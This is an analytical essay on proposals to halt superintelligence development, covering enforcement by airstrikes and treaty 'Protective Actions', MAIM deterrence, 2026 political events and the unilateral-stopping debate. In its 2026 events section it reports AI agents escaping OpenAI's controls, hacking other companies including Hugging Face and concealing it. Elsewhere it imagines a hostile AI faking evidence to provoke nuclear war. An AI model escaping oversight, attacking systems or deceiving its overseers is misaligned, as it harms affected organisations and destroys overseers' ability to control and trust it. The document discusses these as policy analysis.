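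He also argued that private attacks could not stop AI, regardless of their morality. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would replace him. If one company collapsed, others would buy its chips, because Nvidia can sell everything it makes. In the earlier example of six equally dangerous developers, removing one lowers the ten-year risk only from 70 to 64 percent, even if nobody replaces it. Attacks would also reduce public sympathy for the movement.

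This reasoning also limits what governments can achieve by force. Bombing one data center while dozens of others keep running would accomplish almost as little as a private attack. Yudkowsky therefore describes the airstrike as a way to protect a ban that already holds everywhere else. He complains that opponents invented the quotation "bombing datacenters", which leaves out the ban and the governments enforcing it.

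Some commenters doubted that the line between states and private citizens is so clear. One agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but pointed out that governments can also punish arbitrarily. When the English Parliament fought Charles I, its legitimacy came from respecting rules that the king was breaking. Others disputed Yudkowsky's claim that nonviolent movements succeed more often. A participant who had reviewed research on protests was 80 percent confident that violent protests don't work and 90 percent confident that peaceful ones do. A critic replied that successful violent groups tend to hide what they did, and that few researchers would want to publish a paper showing that violence works.

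These are fair doubts about the general history, but Yudkowsky's case against private violence depends mainly on how easily the AI industry replaces people and companies. A member of the forum also argued against it in 2023, saying that someone who thinks the danger is far greater than most experts do should be very cautious about acting on that estimate alone. Recommending a drastic policy to governments is less dangerous, because they will also hear from the other experts. Critch's objection to AI laboratories that plan to destroy their rivals' hardware is similar, since nobody outside such a laboratory can check its judgment.

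### Countries that never signed

A country that joins an agreement can consent in advance to the penalties for breaking it. Yudkowsky wanted to apply those penalties to countries that had refused to join, and one commenter on the forum objected that this is not treaty enforcement. Another thought that if a country outside the Biological Weapons Convention openly built such weapons, the convention's members would respond, perhaps with military force.

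Yudkowsky accepted that most international agreements bind only their signatories and that an alliance that announced such strikes would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. In another discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a reader who thought Israel had been right to attack replied that the strike was still unlawful and that no treaty had authorized it. The reader knew of no treaty that permits force against an outsider unless the outsider attacks first. Governments had limited the spread of nuclear weapons without agreeing to bomb anyone they suspected of having a reactor, and the reader thought such an agreement would be incendiary and set a bad precedent.

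A critic imagined Uganda building an AI to find a cure for a disease that afflicts its people. Foreign governments with which it had no agreement would order it to stop and bomb it if it refused. MIRI's later drafts partly address this objection by letting countries that join continue medical work under supervision. Uganda would have a weaker complaint if it could join without giving up much and still get its cure, but it would still be accepting the terms under threat.

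Yudkowsky cannot easily give up the use of force against violators, because if an AI built anywhere could kill everyone, a halt that exempts countries outside the agreement protects nobody. But any government that sincerely fears a neighbor's research could use the same argument to justify a strike. The precedent is less dangerous if a large coalition must agree on the evidence than if each state may decide for itself.

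Some readers also misunderstood the word "rogue." One took it to mean a reckless private group or a terrorist cell. Someone replied that unless the group operated from a ship in international waters, its computers would be in some country, and bombing them would be a serious attack on that country's territory. If the host government also wanted the group stopped, its own police could do it, so a foreign airstrike would matter mainly if the government were unwilling or unable to act.

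### When a strike would save lives

A strike lowers the expected number of deaths only if

*w* × *k* < *s* × *e* × *p*

where

- *w* is the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war
- *k* is the share of humanity that the war would kill
- *s* is the chance that the site is what it seems
- *e* is the chance that such a site would cause extinction
- *p* is the chance that the strike prevents this

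Suppose the site belongs to a major nuclear power and, to use invented numbers, a strike has a 20 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. The expected death toll is then 10 percent of humanity, or 800 million of 8 billion people. Suppose also that the intelligence services are 80 percent sure of what the site is, and that the strike has a 50 percent chance of preventing the disaster. The right side is then 0.8 × 0.5 × *e*, or 0.4*e*.

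If the extinction risk from the site is 5 percent, the strike would on average save 160 million people, or 2 percent of humanity, and cause five times as many deaths. If the risk is 50 percent, it would save 1.6 billion people, twice as many as it would kill. The strike saves more people than it kills only if the risk is above 25 percent. On these numbers, the forum member who called the plan insane at risks below 20 percent was right, and Yudkowsky is also right if his view of the danger is correct.

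The answer also depends heavily on who owns the site. The table keeps *s* at 80 percent and *p* at 50 percent.

| Country with the site | Chance of nuclear war | Share of humanity killed | Average deaths from war | Extinction risk at which a strike breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons | 1% | 10% | 8 million | 0.25% |
| Small nuclear arsenal | 10% | 2% | 16 million | 0.5% |
| Major power, unlikely to retaliate | 20% | 50% | 800 million | 25% |
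| Major power, even chance of retaliating | 50% | 50% | 2 billion | 63% |

Yudkowsky's later example was a strike on North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear bombs, whereas Vice imagined the United States or China striking the other. A person could consistently support the strike on North Korea and reject the one on China. The table leaves out deaths in a conventional war. Including them would raise every threshold, most noticeably in the top two rows, where so few people die on average.

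Bad intelligence could make a strike seem justified when it isn't. A critic on the forum warned that a hostile AI might get people to start a nuclear war by spreading false evidence of hidden clusters in Russia, much as false claims about Iraqi weapons preceded the 2003 invasion. If the chance that the site is real fell from 80 to 30 percent, the extinction risk needed to justify striking the major power that is unlikely to retaliate would rise from 25 to 67 percent. Even someone who put the extinction risk at 50 percent should then oppose the strike.

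Governments can wait longer if the danger grows slowly. If the site has a 2 percent chance per year of causing extinction, the cumulative risk reaches 25 percent only after about fourteen years, which leaves plenty of time for negotiation. At 20 percent per year, it takes about fifteen months. Waiting may also make the strike less effective, because the owners can fortify the site or copy the finished model to another one.

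The same critic argued that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war would have better options, such as spending trillions on alignment research or cutting off the offending country's chips and internet connections. Such measures would reduce the danger without a war, so a strike should be compared with them rather than with doing nothing. They might not work quickly enough against a country that already has its chips, but there is a strong case for trying them before force.

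Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, while the survivors of a nuclear war could have descendants. Counting extinction as ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive lowers the threshold from 25 percent to 2.5 percent. A forum member considered the proposal an example of naive utilitarianism, in which a quick expected-value calculation seems to justify something terrible. The warning is sensible because nobody can measure any of the five numbers, and plausible changes to them reverse the result. But a government that refuses to estimate the risks must still decide whether to strike, and leaving the site alone also depends on a guess.

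### Threats that might not be believed

Yudkowsky thinks that threatening force without having to use it is not very different morally from using it, but the consequences can be very different. In the example of the major power that is unlikely to retaliate, suppose a threat persuades the country to close the site nine times out of ten, and the allies strike only when it fails. Average deaths from nuclear war fall from 800 million to 80 million. Even if the extinction risk is only 5 percent, the policy saves about 300 million lives on average, because a peaceful closure removes the danger more reliably than a strike.

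But a government that puts the risk at 5 percent would have no reason to strike if its threat failed to deter a rival, since the strike would kill more people than it saved. A rival who knew this would ignore the threat. If the allies put the risk at 50 percent, they would prefer to strike, and the rival should believe them. This is why Yudkowsky wants diplomats to convey sincere fear. The policy works best for leaders who roughly share his view of the danger and can convince others that they do.

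He also wants the allies to be explicit about their willingness to strike. In his addendum of 31 March he imagined that Britain, the United States and China had come to fear large training runs, and that Russia was building a data center. If Russia expected its threat of nuclear retaliation to deter the allies, but they intended to strike anyway, the two sides could enter a war that neither expected. He thought clarity would be extremely important even if the data center were harmless, because the allies would act on what they believed. He later illustrated the danger of vague language with the theory that Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 partly because he misunderstood American diplomats.

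The critic of the strikes expected threats to fail. Suppose China told the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance of compliance below 1 percent, because the Americans would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite further demands. They would probably speed up AI research and move their data centers out of reach. In the numerical example with a 5 percent extinction risk, a threat saves lives on balance only if it succeeds at least two-thirds of the time.

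Yudkowsky's North Korean case is more favorable. The United States and China would make the demand together after stopping their own projects, so they would not be asking North Korea to accept being behind in a race. North Korea would also face two far stronger countries. The critic argued that a treaty would not help if a nuclear-armed country refused to sign, because the allies would be in the same position as before. This seems right if the country is Russia, or if the United States or China withdraws, but it is much less convincing for a small state that depends on Chinese trade.

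### From the airstrike to "Protective Actions"

The drafts published in 2025 make the airstrike one of many possible measures. Article XII of the draft treaty for *If Anyone Builds It* calls these measures Protective Actions, and the November draft by Scher and colleagues has an almost identical article. Any member may act when it has credible evidence that a government or private group is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the agreement. The target may be a member or a non-member, and the action must be necessary and proportionate.

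Except in emergencies, governments must first try other measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If these fail, they may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips, or use military force against its hardware. They may not take territory or try to replace the government. They must publicly identify their targets, explain what would end the action, and stop as soon as the threat is over. The notes to both drafts mention narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort after all diplomacy has failed.

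This changes the emphasis more than the policy. Yudkowsky mentioned only the airstrike in his 2023 sentence, but later explained that a strike should follow only if diplomacy failed. He had one day to write the article, but thought he had worded that part carefully. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave the threat of force unstated. They state it because they consider deterrence essential, and because written rules may make abuse less likely.

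The drafts also set short deadlines for resolving suspicions. A government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with up to ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the Executive Council orders an inspection, the government must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope these deadlines are short enough that members will wait for a ruling before they attack.

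Trade sanctions rarely change a government's mind within two months, which is about how long a project with 100,000 H100 chips would need to match the computation used to train Grok 4. Governments facing such a project would probably invoke the emergency exception and skip the milder steps. A project with 10,000 chips would need about nineteen months, which gives sanctions a better chance. The order of escalation is therefore most realistic for smaller projects, if they are discovered early.

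The treaty for *If Anyone Builds It* also presumes that any unauthorized AI development above its limits aims at superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to prove what the developers intended. But the training limit is well below the scale of GPT-4, so a government could count as seeking superintelligence while training a model weaker than those already in use. The extinction risk from such a model might be tiny, and the proportionality requirement would then have to prevent an attack that the definition seems to justify.

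The Executive Council reviews each action only after it has begun. In the earlier draft, a majority of the fifteen-member council can find that an attack was unjustified. In the November draft, the council initially consists of the United States and China, the countries most able to carry out such attacks, so each would help judge its own conduct. They would watch each other closely, but a country that both wanted to punish would have little protection.

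Members promise not to retaliate against a justified action. This could prevent a limited strike on a member from becoming a war, but the promise doesn't bind outsiders, and Yudkowsky's most dangerous case is an outsider with nuclear weapons. A country that leaves the agreement also remains a possible target. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea as a precedent. North Korea had already left the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the Security Council responded with sanctions but did not authorize bombing.

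The legal basis is also uncertain. Both drafts cite the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. They argue that the speed and scale of the danger may require governments to act before anyone builds a superintelligence. Members could accept this reading among themselves, but an outsider could reasonably object that building a data center is not an attack.

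### What strikes on nuclear facilities show

Governments have used force against weapons programs several times. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq's failure to cooperate with weapons inspectors led to another bombing campaign in 1998. Israel bombed a suspected nuclear facility in Syria in 2007. The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, a computer program that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later, attacking targets that included the Fordow enrichment plant.

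An Effective Altruism Forum member noted that the attacks on Osirak and the Syrian site led to threats and indirect conflict rather than open war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was proposing to bomb Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. The same imbalance existed in Iran in 2025. These cases therefore support the first row of the table, where the chance of nuclear war is low, but provide very little evidence about the other rows.

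The record also suggests that force often delays a program without ending it. Fifteen years after Stuxnet, the United States and Israel still thought they had to bomb Iran's facilities. Yudkowsky believes that if Israel had not destroyed Iraq's reactor, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait, but the forum member who cited the attack acknowledged that historians disagree about its effects. A delay can still be valuable, since a halt is meant to gain time. But if alignment takes decades, the allies may have to strike the same country repeatedly, and each strike would risk war.

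Some differences between reactors and data centers favor enforcement. An AI project depends on chips from a few factories, so a country that loses its data center may be unable to replace it if the allies control the supply. Other differences make enforcement harder. A trained model can fit on one disk, and its owners could move a copy before the missiles arrive, whereas a bombed reactor takes years to rebuild. A strike is therefore much more useful before the training run ends.

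### Deterrence without a treaty

Governments might also threaten each other's AI projects without agreeing to a halt. The safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would expect the others to disable its project if it tried to use AI to dominate them, so it would have little reason to try.

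Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from a fear that MIRI largely shares, that people would probably lose control of AI systems allowed to do AI research at full speed with today's safeguards. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They wrote that a treaty would be "toothless" without verification, and that states would break it if they did not face the threat of force. MIRI's drafts try to provide both verification and the threat of force.

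They also reject a single national project to build superintelligence first. Satellites could easily find its data center, and China would have strong reasons to attack before the project succeeded, whether it feared American domination or an AI that nobody could control. Under MAIM, the same vulnerability would restrain every country. Besides deterrence, they want to keep AI chips from terrorists and rogue states, and they want the major powers to continue competing economically.

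*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes possible attacks under MAIM ranging from covert sabotage and open computer attacks to physical strikes. Sabotage can make sense at a much lower extinction risk than an airstrike. If sabotage has a 1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity, and succeeds half as often as the strike in the earlier example, it breaks even at an extinction risk of 2.5 percent, compared with 25 percent for the strike. A government that thought the risk was 5 percent could therefore reasonably sabotage a project, but should not bomb it.

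MAIM requires much less of governments than a halt does. Each government only has to watch its rivals and be able to damage their projects, without admitting foreign inspectors or trusting other governments' promises. But without inspections, a state might mistake an ordinary data center for a bid for superintelligence, or fail to notice a real bid until it was nearly complete. An agreement with inspections would make both mistakes less likely among its members, but they would still need intelligence services to judge outsiders.

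*Against racing to AGI* raises a longer-term problem. Once technical progress lets developers advance AI without large data centers, a rival could have no targets worth destroying. MIRI's halt faces the same problem, but its drafts also restrict research. MAIM has no comparable restraint on algorithms, so its threats would probably lose their effect sooner.

The same critique warns that states might protect their projects so well against sabotage and cyberattacks that rivals could stop them only with missiles. That would make deterrence unstable and could lead to nuclear war. MIRI's drafts reduce this danger among members by keeping large chip clusters at declared, monitored sites and forbidding members to hide them from one another's satellites. A non-member could still build underground, and the allies would then have to choose between a missile attack and letting the project continue.

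## Winning the agreement of governments

Inspections, research bans and strikes all depend on a group of governments that wants to stop AI development. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist and don't expect governments to adopt it soon, but they want a text ready in case leaders change their minds. They also concede that the agreement would mean giving up some benefits of better AI, ending the American lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and possibly exposing secrets to inspectors.

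Governments could accept their case without sharing Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster. Many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, and governments already take strict precautions against accidents, such as those in the nuclear industry, that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Scher and colleagues add that a government might want a halt to prevent mass unemployment, misuse or war, even if it doesn't worry about misaligned AI. These other motives make the potential coalition larger but probably less stable, because a government that joined to protect jobs may want the halt to end sooner than one that fears extinction.

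### Why the agreement starts with the United States and China

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but left everyone else free to continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

These figures come from comparisons of models from 2025, and they measure only how long a rival would need to reach the point where the leader stopped. Nobody knows how far that point is from superintelligence. The delay could exceed six months, because rivals often learn by copying the leader and might slow down once it stops. Still, the delay would have to be many times longer to matter to someone who thinks alignment will take decades.

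The two countries also host most of the leading developers, and each is powerful enough to wreck an agreement it dislikes. The draft therefore makes them the only initial members of its Executive Council. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is easier to change quickly when few parties have to consent. The council could later admit states with great power or special leverage over AI. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, would be an obvious candidate.

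Other countries may resent rules written by two rivals that both already have advanced AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that people who expect AI to be a revolution like industrialization, and remember what happened to countries that industrialized late, naturally object when a small group in one country decides who gets the technology. They would likely object for the same reason if two countries decided.

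### Drawing in other countries

Scher and colleagues propose that the coalition first attract countries by offering them some security and the use of its AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. If that failed, it would turn to economic sanctions and visa bans. The researchers expect most countries to join willingly once governments understand the danger. They think a coalition led by a sufficiently worried United States and China could bring in the rest or suppress their AI projects.

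It seems plausible that most countries would accept the offer, because the coalition would control nearly all new chips. A country that refused would be left with hardware that becomes obsolete within a few years, while neighbors that joined could keep using modern AI in their hospitals and businesses. The offer is least attractive to a country that wants superintelligence for military reasons, since the coalition would withhold it. A country that stayed out while everyone else stopped would also face less competition in building superintelligence.

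Soares does not think even a friendly country could be left to decide for itself whether to develop superintelligence. In a podcast interview that Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, he said he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centers if they had a real chance of producing a superintelligence.

### Adopting the agreement in stages

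Governments could accept the agreement in stages. Scher and colleagues include a version that builds from present arrangements to the full halt as political will grows.

Registering chips and protecting whistleblowers are natural early steps, since both are useful even to a government that hasn't decided to halt development. The United States and China could also practice inspections on a few civilian data centers. Each would learn whether the other keeps its promises before much depends on them.

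Gradual adoption could take too long. Suppose the ban on large training runs begins only after three two-year stages, and the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level every year. After six years, a run at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what 7 × 10^26 FLOP does today, which is more than the computation used to train Grok 4. To restrict abilities as much as the draft's limit would today, governments would have to start with a limit hundreds of times lower and then find much smaller clusters.

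Staging therefore works best if the early steps are quick, or if they prepare for a sudden change of opinion. In the second case, most of the delay comes from waiting for leaders to act, and the preparations shorten the work that remains once they do. Politicians might also treat a register of chips as enough and go no further, as MIRI feared when it refused to campaign for moderate measures.

### Signs that political will is forming

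*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached far more people than MIRI's earlier work. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien call the book an instant bestseller and list admirers as different as the television host Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of the book in Congress in January 2026.

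Reviewers took the book seriously without necessarily believing it. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) noted that Yudkowsky had once predicted nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but added that an overconfident doomsayer can still be right. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* said the only question that mattered was whether the book's central claim is correct.

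In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Bannon and Prince Harry. The proposed prohibition is close to a halt because it has no fixed end date. But the statement doesn't mention chips, inspections or force, so a signatory may still reject most of what MIRI thinks a prohibition requires.

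The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. Of these, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The 64 percent combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would allow development once it is proven safe, and the institute itself campaigns for a prohibition. The result shows that few Americans want an unrestricted race, but it is much weaker evidence of how many would accept foreign inspectors in American data centers or a threat of war to enforce the ban.

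Poll answers also depend on what kind of stop people imagine. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary supporter proposes that the United States and China both stop training new models, but the opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead. The supporter would rather discuss whether China might refuse, or agree and then cheat. If a poll doesn't mention China, respondents may assume either that China would stop too or that it wouldn't.

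### The events of 2026

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien published their assessment on 16 September 2026, a year after the book, and thought a great deal had changed. AI agents could now do software tasks that take people hours, and by March Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could hack about as well as a national government. In May agents began escaping OpenAI's controls and reached the internet, and in July they broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that it was much worse than the company had first suggested.

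These events support some of their premises better than others. They show that a leading developer can lose control of its systems and be slow to tell the public. But people regained control of these agents, and the events don't show that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

According to Gioino, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and many of them tried to conceal it. Soares found the incident hopeful because it showed the public that parts of his argument were right, and nobody knows of any lasting harm. He still thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left.

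Gioino reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work might kill everyone by 2030. That month, Soares wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) that a weaker version of his view had become mainstream among AI researchers, namely that a rush to superintelligence carries at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction. The draft agreement bases its appeal to governments on the same figure.

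Coxon gave a warning but didn't say what to do about it. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that he had left out the most essential question. Others were already calling for government action. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reported in June that the institute had used an article in The Hill to ask the US government to lead a global halt, and that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson had ended a public debate by endorsing a treaty to ban superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning.

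Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, described the change in *AI 185 preference cascade*. In a preference cascade, people who privately hold an unpopular view say so once enough others have. Suppose 100 legislators privately favor a halt. One will speak first, another after one colleague has, another after two, and so on, until all 100 have spoken. But if the legislator who was waiting for one colleague waits for two instead, nobody follows the first speaker, although private opinion has hardly changed.

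So public silence is poor evidence that a halt has no support, and support could appear suddenly. But a cascade only reveals opinions people already hold, so it doesn't persuade those who sincerely think the danger is remote.

ControlAI's work in Canada gives some idea of how legislators respond when asked. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026), the leader of that work reports briefing over 135 of the roughly 428 members of the Canadian parliament since July 2025. More than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support the group's statement. If he briefed all of them, they make up about three in ten of those he met, a high rate for a campaign he described as a one-man army. But a politician risks little by signing a statement, and Canada could not make the United States or China stop.

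The most direct attempt at a ban came in the United States. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence, with up to twenty years in prison for some violations. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need approval before release. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

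The bill's permanent ban is stricter than MIRI's draft, which would let development resume once it was safe. The bill is much weaker in other respects: it binds only people under American law, and its pause on advanced AI would end when the rules were ready, whether or not anyone had solved alignment. Developers might then approach superintelligence step by step while officials tried to recognize the last safe step.

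Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Donald Trump had resisted even milder oversight. Mowshowitz wrote that it was suddenly "not so crazy" to think such a ban might pass. These views are compatible, since a measure that was unthinkable a few weeks earlier can become possible but still be unlikely to pass.

### What leaders and companies have offered instead

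Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. Axios reported that after their September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said that AI should always remain under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

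None of this limits what either country may train, and neither has agreed to let the other count its chips. The talks are still the closest thing yet to an early stage of MIRI's plan, because the same two governments would have to lead it and a channel for incidents could later carry complaints about violations. Progress from there may be slow. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but didn't agree on limits for their long-range missiles until 1972.

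More than 1,100 employees of AI companies made a more specific request in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026. They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This resembles MIRI's off switch, since they want governments to have the means to slow AI research but do not ask them in the letter to stop it now. A halt would presumably need some of the same tools, such as ways to check what chips are doing.

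Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out legislation in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its five principles:

- developers must assess the risks of their models
- outsiders must test and audit them
- evaluators must work inside the companies with access like that of employees
- a speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people to slow them down
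- government must be able to pace the most advanced development

Amodei opposes a general pause, but he would give the government power to block risky training. He also suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

The effect of such a wait depends on how fast companies develop new models. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every four months, or six in two years. Adding a 75-day wait to each cycle would reduce that to about four. If automated research shortened the cycle to one month, the company would produce 24 models in two years without the wait and about seven with it. The rule therefore becomes more valuable as research speeds up, but it still lets companies produce stronger models, while a halt would allow none.

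Officials with the power to block training runs could bring about a halt if they blocked every dangerous run, but they would have to identify the danger case by case. Nobody can do that reliably, which is why the draft agreement prohibits all training above a fixed size. American legislation also leaves Chinese developers free to continue.

Later that month Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Under the proposal, a company could pass each limit after demonstrating adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

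Their suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Developers can forecast perplexity from the size of a training run more reliably than they can forecast most abilities, which helps anyone who wants to stop before a limit. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push companies toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions and can make it more capable without improving its predictions of text.

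OpenAI's proposal differs from a halt mainly in that its limits are meant to rise. It allows AI to exceed human ability from the start, and it relies on safeguards that, in Yudkowsky's view, people can't test on weaker systems. It also begins as an agreement between companies, so it would not restrain a developer that refused to join.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was using regulation for its own benefit. The charge is a reasonable warning about expensive audits, which a large company can afford more easily than a new one. It fits a halt less well, because a halt would forbid the leading companies to build the products their investors are paying for. But the draft agreement would let them keep selling existing models while preventing newcomers from training better ones.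 Governments would have to regulate prices or access if they didn't want to protect those companies from competition.

### Whether one company should stop alone

Soares asks why the companies don't stop if they are so worried. They usually answer that others would continue. In the autumn of 2026 this became a dispute over what critics call unilateral stopping, after Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, published the essay *Against SURA*.

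SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Under the definition quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, companies worried about alignment must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them. Worried employees, including safety researchers, should resign, and a worried country should restrict AI even if it expects others to continue.

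Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, using the term more broadly than the AI Futures Project does. But he thinks it will probably fail. He calls everything else Plan C, in which safety-minded companies try to be ahead when AI becomes dangerous, then pause and use their lead to work on alignment. He argues that if these companies stop now, less careful ones will take the lead and nobody will be able to carry out Plan C. He also thinks that stopping unilaterally would make a global pause less likely.

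The draft agreement's estimate that an American pause gains only about six months supports part of his argument. The United States could start a worldwide halt by stopping alone, but such a short delay cannot replace one.

An invented example shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose a global pause has a 10 percent chance of happening if the careful company keeps working, and the risk of catastrophe under a pause is 10 percent. Without a pause, the risk depends on who builds superintelligence. The table shows how likely a global pause would have to become for the company to reduce the total risk by stopping alone. In the last column, the company resumes work if nobody follows its example. By then it has lost some of its lead, which raises its own risk from 40 to 45 percent in the first row, and from 90 to 91 percent in the second.

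| Risk if the careful company builds it | Risk if a rival builds it | Needed chance of a global pause, if the company stops for good | Needed chance, if it may resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 46% | 23% |
| 90% | 95% | 15% | 11% |

Someone who expects a careful company to do much better than its rivals should want strong evidence that others would follow before that company stops for good. But if someone expects nearly everyone to fail at alignment, stopping loses little, and even a slight increase in the chance of a pause is enough to justify it. Alexander acknowledges this when he says that SURA makes sense to people who think alignment is nearly hopeless under Plan C, as MIRI's leaders do.

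Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen, and that many of the ways humanity might survive involve Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks most of the actions in dispute help both plans, even if not equally, and that a moderate campaign for stopping would probably improve the prospects of Plan C too. He also thinks it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone unless one has a very good reason.

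He thinks resignations that raise the alarm obviously work. Coxon's resignation is the best evidence. Soares had advised Coxon to consider organizing his colleagues instead of quitting, and was later very glad that Coxon ignored the advice. But losing one researcher does a company little harm, so Coxon's resignation doesn't show what would happen if the whole company dropped out of the race. It mainly shows that even an experienced campaigner can misjudge which action will influence the public.

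In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving proposes that a leading company announce that it is stopping research on making AI more capable and move the staff to alignment and products. It would resume training if nobody followed. The company could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with its rivals, and then adapt the definition as others joined.

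Irving doubts that promising to stop if the others do is always easier than stopping first, because each company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others had stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A company that has already stopped gives its rivals something definite to respond to. Under his version, the company also loses less if the plan fails, as the last column of the table illustrates, though it may find it hard to judge when it has waited long enough.

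The economist Nicholas Decker sided with Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. He argues that safety measures are expensive, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. If he is right, the companies have time to negotiate a joint pause, which weakens the case for racing as well as the case for stopping alone.

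Buterin rejects Plan C on moral and practical grounds. He thinks it amounts to saying that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. Alexander himself had once praised methods, such as open debate, that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Racing works equally well for both, and every company can believe that it is the responsible one. Critch had similarly argued that if a laboratory planned a pivotal act, its rivals would race harder.

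In a later reply, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander said he too preferred bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that those companies might fail to arrange one.

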